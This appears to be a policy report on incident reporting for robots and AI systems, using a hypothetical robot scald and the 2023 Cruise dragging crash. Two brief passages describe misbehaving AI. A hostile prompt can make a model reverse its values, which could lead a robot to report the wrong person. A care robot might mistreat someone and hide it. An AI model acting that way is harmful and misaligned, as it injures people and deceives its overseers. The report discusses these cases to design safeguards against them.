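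The two notices go to different authorities. Each should mention the other, or neither authority will know that the accident and the leak are connected. Under the changes the Council supports, the second deadline would move to Saturday morning.

#### The first 15 days

The company does not yet have a 15-day deadline under the AI Act, but its supplier may have one. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists 15 days for serious harm to health involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk. If the supplier's model is in that class and contributed to the harm, and the supplier heard about the scald on February 2, it has until February 17 to report.

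By now the logs show that the arm followed the operator's command rather than the model's plan. The company should report the sequence of events to the authority and the visitor and say that it is still investigating the cause, even though attributing the incident to operator error would close the case quickly.

#### The final report

Further analysis shows that the operator's command took 0.9 seconds to reach the robot. The visitor leaned forward during that time, and the robot carried out the outdated command. On April 12 the company installs software that rejects commands older than 0.3 seconds. In its final report, the company lists the delay and the lack of a check on the command's age as causes, and says that the operator's command was reasonable given the picture on the screen.

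Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's form includes a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term. Here the end date could be the moment of the spill, the day the burn healed or the day of the correction, so the company should explain which it used. Sidhu and colleagues also find that the form's questions about impact focus narrowly on users. The visitor was not using the robot, so the company should describe the injury in a free-text field.

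The supplier may have to send further reports. According to act legal, these are an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. A supplier that first reported on February 17 would have to send an update around March 17 and a final report by June 11, counting from the correction.

### EU and US notices side by side

| Matter | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The scald | Manufacturer reports through the EU portal, without undue delay | Company reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if the facts suggest a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury |
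| The misdirected video | Data-protection authority within 72 hours, and the visitor because the risk is high | Often no notice, because many state laws cover only listed types of data |
| The model's part in the scald | Supplier tells the AI Office, if its model poses systemic risk and contributed | Under California law, developer reports only if a frontier model was involved and it counts as a loss of control |
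| An explanation of the scald to the visitor | Not required by these rules | Not required by these rules |

The US product-safety duty depends on what the accident reveals about the product, not on the injury alone. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a reportable hazard. One spill with an unknown cause might not be enough, but four similar spills probably would be. A US company could therefore have a shorter deadline than its EU counterpart, or no duty at all, depending on the information it already has.

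The oddest result is in the last row, where a visitor in the EU has a right to be notified about the video but not about the burn.

### What the visitor should receive

A letter sent on Thursday, February 4 could read as follows.

> At 6:10 p.m. on February 1, one of our robots poured hot tea over your left forearm. A member of our staff was connected to the robot and could steer it. We do not yet know whether the command, the software or a mechanical fault caused the accident. The robot was running software that we installed on January 28. In the previous 90 days, our robots served about 450,000 hot drinks, spilled hot liquid close to people three times and injured one person. We have a 14-second video of the accident and a longer recording from that day. We will keep both until any claim or investigation ends, and you can ask us for a copy. By mistake, our software also sent the short video,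 which shows your face and your injury, to another customer. The customer says they have deleted it. We have stopped all our robots from carrying hot drinks. We reported the accident on February 2 and the misdirected video today. The reference numbers and both authorities' contact details are below. You can call the person named below with any questions, and you do not have to sign anything to receive this information. We will write again by February 16, even if we still do not know the cause.

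A cautious lawyer would most want to delete the sentence about the three earlier spills, but it states the fact that the visitor is least able to discover alone. Including the number of drinks served keeps the sentence fair to the company.

The offer of a copy matters because data-protection law may be the visitor's easiest way to get the evidence. The Council's position would let companies treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show an "abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A single request for video of one's own injury should fall well short of that standard.

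### Reports made by AI agents themselves

In the scalding case, people wrote every notice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents also report incidents, including ones they only witness. The paper is mainly about software agents, whose developers often cannot see what happens after one agent affects another. Developers of pavement robots can have the same problem. If one company's delivery robot knocks over a cyclist and drives on, another company's robot may have the only clear view of the accident.

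The proposal has three parts: tools for agents to collect information and file reports, filters to remove worthless reports, and a way to analyse and respond to the rest. Chan and colleagues see particular value in watching agents that people run on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. A company would have similar difficulty monitoring a robot that runs offline.

*Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots* (2020) considers the harder case of a robot that deliberately mistreats someone and may try to hide it, when the victim may be unable to complain. It proposes combining audits with reports on a blockchain, a kind of shared ledger. A ledger preserves false reports too, so the report has to come from a separate monitor, or at least include data from one.

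#### A ladder for reports about the company

A robot might also report its own maker, for example if the company keeps video that a household has refused to share. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, set out conditions for treating such a disclosure as protected whistleblowing:

- The report goes through an authorised channel and alleges wrongdoing by the company that makes or deploys the machine.
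- The machine had legitimate access to the information it discloses.
- The claim is coherent, and reliable evidence such as logs does not contradict it.
- The report goes first to the company's internal compliance staff, unless the matter is urgent.

An urgent report can go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. Other reports can go there if the internal stage fails. The system replaces the reporter's name with a pseudonym, and only designated investigators can look up who the reporter is.

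This approach is more careful than letting a robot email anyone, but it gives the robot's producer a great deal of control. Slavkovik and colleagues themselves note that the producer can monitor and change the machine's internal workings, so the producer could remove the reporting function. The evidence check is also weak if the producer's own logs repeat a robot's mistake, such as recording a red light as green. An outside body would need to hold a copy of the reporting software and test it occasionally with staged events.

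#### False reports

Accidental false alarms alone could overwhelm a regulator. If every alarm from a fleet of 1,000 robots went straight to the regulator, it would receive about 106,000 reports a year, roughly 11 times as many as NHTSA expects from all the vehicle companies it covers. More than two-thirds would be false. Robots should therefore report to the company's triage system, which can pass serious cases on to the regulator.

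Emergency calls are the main exception, but they still need a check. If robots wrongly detected an emergency once in 100,000 tasks, a fleet doing 200,000 tasks a day would make two false calls a day. A robot could first ask aloud whether the person needs help, then connect a remote operator, and call directly only if nobody answers within seconds.

Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could flood regulators with convincing reports to distract them from real incidents. Tying each report to a verified person or company would help, but it could discourage honest reports. For robots, a signature from the recorder would at least show which machine sent the report.

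An attacker might also change the robot's judgement. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge possible actions by robots and AI systems in situations from science fiction (*SciFi-Benchmark*, 2025). Without written rules, it matched 79.4 per cent of the answers on which all the human raters agreed. When it was prompted to swap good and bad, agreement fell to 23.3 per cent. With the most robust rules, agreement was 91.5 per cent normally and 92.3 per cent under the hostile prompt.

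The comparison somewhat overstates how much the rules help, because the model without them was asked a vaguer question. The best set of rules was also more than 300,000 characters long, too long for most people to check. The test covered how the model chose actions, not how it reported incidents, but a robot that can be persuaded to reverse its values could presumably be persuaded to report the wrong person. Fixed triggers, such as an injury or an ignored stop command, are safer than asking the model whether an event seems wrong.

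#### Reports about people at home

A home robot sees much more of the people it lives with than of its manufacturer. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss an example from earlier research in which a smart house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. They favour very strong privacy protection in the home, and they treat reports about users as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's, rather than as whistleblowing.

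That is the right starting point for robots too. A robot can report its own behaviour automatically, because the household accepted a machine whose maker has to keep it safe. If it sees another company's robot hurt someone, it can send that company the time, the place and the other robot's identifier, and keep the video until an investigator asks for it. It should report what people do in their own homes only when someone's life is in immediate danger. A wider rule would also make robots less safe, because a family that expects the robot to inform on it will cover the camera, so the robot won't record the next scald.

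The law has not yet settled how to treat machines that report wrongdoing. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it also protects an engineer who builds a machine to do the reporting, and who is liable when the machine wrongly accuses someone.

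## Why incidents go unreported and what changes that

Every reporting duty relies on someone noticing an event and describing it fully, but the company responsible may lose money or customers by reporting it. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that a fleet is safe or that the company misses or hides events. The table lists five ways reporting fails.

| Failure | Example | Sign in the data |
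|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects the event | Ford learned of one fatal crash from social media | Police, hospital or press accounts with no company record |
| The company knows but does not report | Staff file an injury as an ordinary complaint | Complaints, repairs or lawsuits with no matching report |
| The report omits the key fact | Cruise's first two reports on its crash in October 2023 | An account that ends before the recording does |
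| The public cannot read the report | A carmaker claims that its account of a crash is confidential | An entry with no description |
| The count has no exposure | A public monitor counts events in the news | A number that rises with use or press attention |

In October 2023, NHTSA began investigating how Cruise's driverless taxis behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) published. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. Those two may not have met the reporting threshold, but an agency that read only company reports would have missed them.

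Incident counts also mislead without data on how much the systems are used. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that incidents in the OECD's monitor rose by almost 50 per cent between April and October. More harm, wider use of AI or more press coverage could each explain the rise.

It is hard to establish how many incidents go unreported, because counting them requires a second source to compare with the reports. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) said that many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes, but gave no figure.

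### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

Cruise later explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. The car also did not detect the woman beneath it.

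The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents to find out what Cruise's staff knew. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer who had studied the data told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

#### What the regulators saw and heard

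NHTSA had emailed Cruise that morning to ask how the car moved after the impact and whether the system or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. According to an employee's notes from the preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team agreed to play the full 45-second video and wait for questions.

Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging during the meeting. The connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. NHTSA received a copy of the video that afternoon and learned of the dragging from watching the footage.

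Cruise next met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* states that the video ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had played all of it, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Both accounts could be true if the connection failed during the last part. Either way, Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging, and the department learned of it from another government agency. Cruise discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments the same day.

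#### What the written reports left out

NHTSA asks on its form for a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise assigned the description to a paralegal, who said he did not know the car had dragged the pedestrian. Colleagues edited his draft, changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the car's second movement, when the dragging happened.

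The ten-day update repeated the omission because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for any news of the incident, particularly of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal then reported no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on November 3, a month after the crash.

Cruise had the information before its first report was due, so a longer deadline would not have prevented the reporting failure. The company needed a rule that someone who had seen the whole recording must approve the report.

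#### Penalties

| Authority | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | June 2024 | Fine of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Civil penalty of $1.5 million and extra reporting for at least two years |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

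According to the California DMV order, the DMV based its suspension on both the car's behaviour and the omission, which it treated as misrepresenting safety information. The CPUC, which regulates passenger services, imposed the maximum penalty it could, Carrier Management (2024) reported. According to a CPUC ruling, the penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld the full details, or $112,500 in total. Cruise had offered $75,000.

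NHTSA's *Consent Order* also records that Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff intended to mislead regulators. But General Motors and Cruise had hired the firm, and it did not interview the regulators. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The charge concerned the written report, while the firm's finding mainly concerned the meetings.

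The fines total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Losing the permits mattered more, because it immediately stopped the driverless service in California. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive and nine other employees were among those who left.

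### What direct access would have changed

Cruise's recorder worked, and the full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., more than eight hours before the meeting with NHTSA. The system did not notify Cruise's staff until 6:28 a.m., because it sent the notice only after the car had uploaded all its other data. An independent recorder would have captured much the same footage.

Direct access would have made more difference. If the video had gone to both regulators automatically, NHTSA could have watched it before the meeting, and the DMV would have had it ten days earlier. A bad connection or a paused video would then have mattered little.

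Video alone is still easy to misread. The recording combined nine camera views, and the dragging was visible in one of them. A Cruise vice-president who helped show the video to the mayor's office said she had not noticed the car dragging the woman. A short log of the car's movements, taken from the wheels, would have been clearer: impact, stop, 20 feet forward, stop. The log should not rely on the control system's interpretation, which was "side impact".

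Giving regulators access to the data does not correct the public record either. NHTSA had the video on the first afternoon, but Cruise's written account stayed wrong for a month. Software could compare each written report with the movement log and flag any movement the report omits.

### Crash accounts withheld as confidential

The renewal that NHTSA requested in May 2026 still lets companies claim confidentiality for their written accounts of crashes, despite Consumer Reports' objection. Companies usually justify secrecy by saying that details of how a system behaved can reveal trade secrets.

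The Cruise case supports publishing more incident accounts, because withholding an account also hides any mistakes in it. A local politician told a Forbes reporter that the car had dragged the woman, and the magazine published the allegation on October 6. Anyone who knew this could have noticed that Cruise's written account omitted the dragging, but only if that account was public.

Companies can resolve most of the conflict between reporting incidents and protecting confidential information by separating what the vehicle did from how its software decided to do it. A competitor might learn something useful from the rule the software uses to tell a side impact from a frontal one, but not from the fact that the car moved 20 feet with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise made this separation when it published an engineering firm's analysis of the crash with the confidential parts blacked out.

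### Why the best-instrumented fleet can look worst

A company that collects more data learns of more crashes and so has more to report. Suppose two companies' fleets each drive 10 million miles and each have 40 reportable crashes. The first company's cars send it crash data automatically, and it learns of 90 per cent of the crashes. The second relies on customers and the press, and learns of 30 per cent. The first reports 36 crashes and the second 12, so the first looks three times as dangerous. Even if the first halved its crashes to 20, it would still report 18, more than the second.

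Dividing by mileage does not help here, because both fleets drove the same distance. A regulator also needs to know what share of vehicles send crash data, what triggers a message, and when either changed. Otherwise a company that installs better sensors will suddenly appear more dangerous, which gives its competitors a reason not to do the same.

The same applies to robots in homes, where a maker that adds a "that was wrong" button will receive complaints that its competitors never hear about. Regulators can reduce the problem by comparing fleets on events that become known whether or not the robot's sensors detect them, such as injuries treated in hospital.

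### Whether recording harm creates a liability

McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies do not share incidents mainly because of the legal risk. Someone who sues over a defective product has to prove harm, and a company's own incident file may contain the proof. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database for companies and governments to pool their data, and writes that eight years later this has not happened as hoped. The legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

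Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which avoid the words "harm" and "incident". These preserve some of the information, but a scald recorded as "customer unhappy with drink service" will be hard to find in a later search for burns.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in a Bloomberg Government article that reporting incidents could invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argued in the same article that reporting lowers the legal risk. She said a company in court must show that it acted reasonably, and if it took part in shared monitoring and made improvements as a result, it has documents to prove it.

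Whether an incident record helps or hurts a company in a liability case depends on what the company does after making it. A file showing three spills followed by a correction is good evidence of care, but without the correction it is very damaging, because it proves that the company knew about the problem. Fear of liability therefore discourages record-keeping most in companies that do not expect to act on their records. But even a careful company cannot correct every fault before the next injury, so its lawyers have some reason to worry.

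Not keeping records is also risky. In the lawsuit over the Tesla crash in Florida, the company's failure to produce data became a separate dispute. Cruise was criminally charged over its report on a crash rather than for the crash itself. Prosecutors credited Cruise for publishing its internal investigation and sharing some legally privileged documents.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This would probably make robots safer, but an injured visitor might never see the underlying record. Confidentiality should therefore cover the company's analysis but not the robot's original logs.

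### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Penalties* make withholding information more expensive, but only if somebody discovers the omission. Cruise's omission was discovered because NHTSA had the video. After an accident in a home, the company may have the only recording, so the chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine. The penalties in the Cruise case don't show whether other companies changed their reporting.

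#### Immunity and confidentiality

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System gives people in aviation a reason to report their own mistakes. It is voluntary, protects those who report from civil liability and from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) penalties such as licence suspensions, and releases reports only in anonymous form. The FAA runs it together with NASA, which cannot suspend a pilot's licence. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares the system with ten others.

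Gailmard and colleagues credit the system with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. A fall in accidents would be stronger evidence, but it would be hard to attribute to one programme because aircraft, training and air traffic control were also improving. They also warn that even voluntary systems that protect reporters can miss many events.

Immunity for reporting an incident suits individuals better than companies. A remote operator who steered a robot into someone knows things that no log contains, but may stay silent to keep the job. Giving the operator immunity does little harm to the injured person if the company remains liable, whereas immunity for the company could leave that person without compensation. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct.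 An injured person could still sue under such a rule.

#### Whistleblowers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends clear protection for whistleblowers, which some Cruise staff might have used. The employee who had set up the company's NHTSA reporting system was on holiday at the time, and thought the report should have included the dragging. Another employee asked before a company meeting why the written report left it out. Others recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed.

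A confidential line to the regulator could have exposed the omission sooner, but such a line helps only when employees know about both the event and the report. If one team handles accidents and another writes reports, few people may know enough to notice an omission.

#### Outside audits of logs

An auditor can look for events that the company knew about but did not report. The auditor should sample from the recorder's log, because the submitted reports leave these events out. If 5 per cent of the events that a company closed without a report should have been reported, a random sample of 60 closed events, as many as the example company's staff review in a day, has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

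Cruise's review of its old reports shows that even a self-audit can find omissions. Cruise did that review only after a serious injury and a federal investigation, but a routine audit would not depend on either. An audit of logs still misses anything the robot never recorded.

#### Reports from users and hospitals

For medical devices, US law requires reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals, and patients and clinicians can add their own. The additional reporters matter because a manufacturer may never hear that its device hurt someone. Gailmard and colleagues also describe RADAR, a partnership between academic researchers and regulators set up in 1998. It identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed, faster than the US drug regulator did alone.

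Hospital reports can also measure under-reporting. If hospitals treat 40 people for injuries from one maker's robots and the maker has reported 10 of these cases, the maker is reporting about a quarter of the injuries serious enough for treatment. This requires hospitals to record that a robot was involved and who made it, but a patient may not know the maker. A label on the robot and one extra question on the admission form would help.

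Of the laws discussed here, breach notification laws have the best estimates of a reporting rule's effect. But Kesari's figures measure identity theft rather than the share of breaches reported, so they support involving a regulator but don't show how to make companies report honestly.

### The cost of too many reports

Strict penalties can also lead to unnecessary reports. NHTSA estimates that filing a crash report costs a company about $250 in labour. The penalty for failing to file one can reach $27,874 a day. A company that considered only these two sums would file whenever it thought the chance of the maximum one-day penalty was above about 1 in 110.

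If broad reporting criteria led to 10,000 needless reports a year, reading each for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. An agency could afford the staff. The greater danger is that staff start to skim and give a serious incident no more attention than a scratched bumper. Gailmard and colleagues warn that such criteria can overwhelm agencies in this way.

They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events at first, with voluntary reports for the rest. Jeanmarie proposes a similar system in which reporting near misses is voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues note that others want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, partly because small harms can add up to a serious one. Automatic monthly totals would address much of that concern without requiring a written report for every event.

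McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, which are politically easier because reporting them exposes companies less directly to lawsuits. For robots, reporting would need to go further, because they can injure people without an attacker being involved. Reporting only security incidents would cover a hacker taking over a robot's arm but not a robot spilling tea on a visitor.

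### How to tell an honest fleet from a dangerous one

Suppose two fleets of home robots each run for a million hours in a year.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor events and near misses reported | 900 | 30 |
| Serious injuries reported | 3 | 3 |
| Serious injuries found in hospital records | 3 | 9 |

Hospital records suggest that Fleet B is more dangerous than Fleet A. They also show that A reported every serious injury, while B reported only a third of its own. A newspaper that counted reports would instead call A about 27 times as dangerous, because A sent 903 reports and B sent 33.

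The evidence that B's robots are more dangerous is weaker than it looks, because if both fleets were equally safe, chance alone would put nine or more of the 12 injuries in B about 7 per cent of the time. The evidence of a reporting failure is much stronger, because six people went to hospital and no report followed. A regulator should therefore first ask B's maker why it did not report those six cases.

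The ratio of minor to serious events is another sign of underreporting. A has 300 minor reports for each serious injury and B has 10, which suggests that B's maker either fails to detect minor events or doesn't report them. It could also mean that B's robots have few incidents but a larger share of them are serious. An audit of B's logs would help distinguish these explanations.

A maker can also report every injury and still have a dangerous fleet. If hospital records showed nine injuries from fleet A and its maker had reported all nine, the maker would need to fix the robots but would not deserve a penalty for concealment. Punishing it for the number of its reports would teach other makers to report less.

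All these comparisons require data on exposure, such as miles driven. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage from every company, but its agreement with Cruise required the company to report mileage by postal area every 90 days, along with software updates and known traffic violations. NHTSA therefore obtained the figures it needed to judge Cruise's crash reports only after Cruise had filed incomplete reports.
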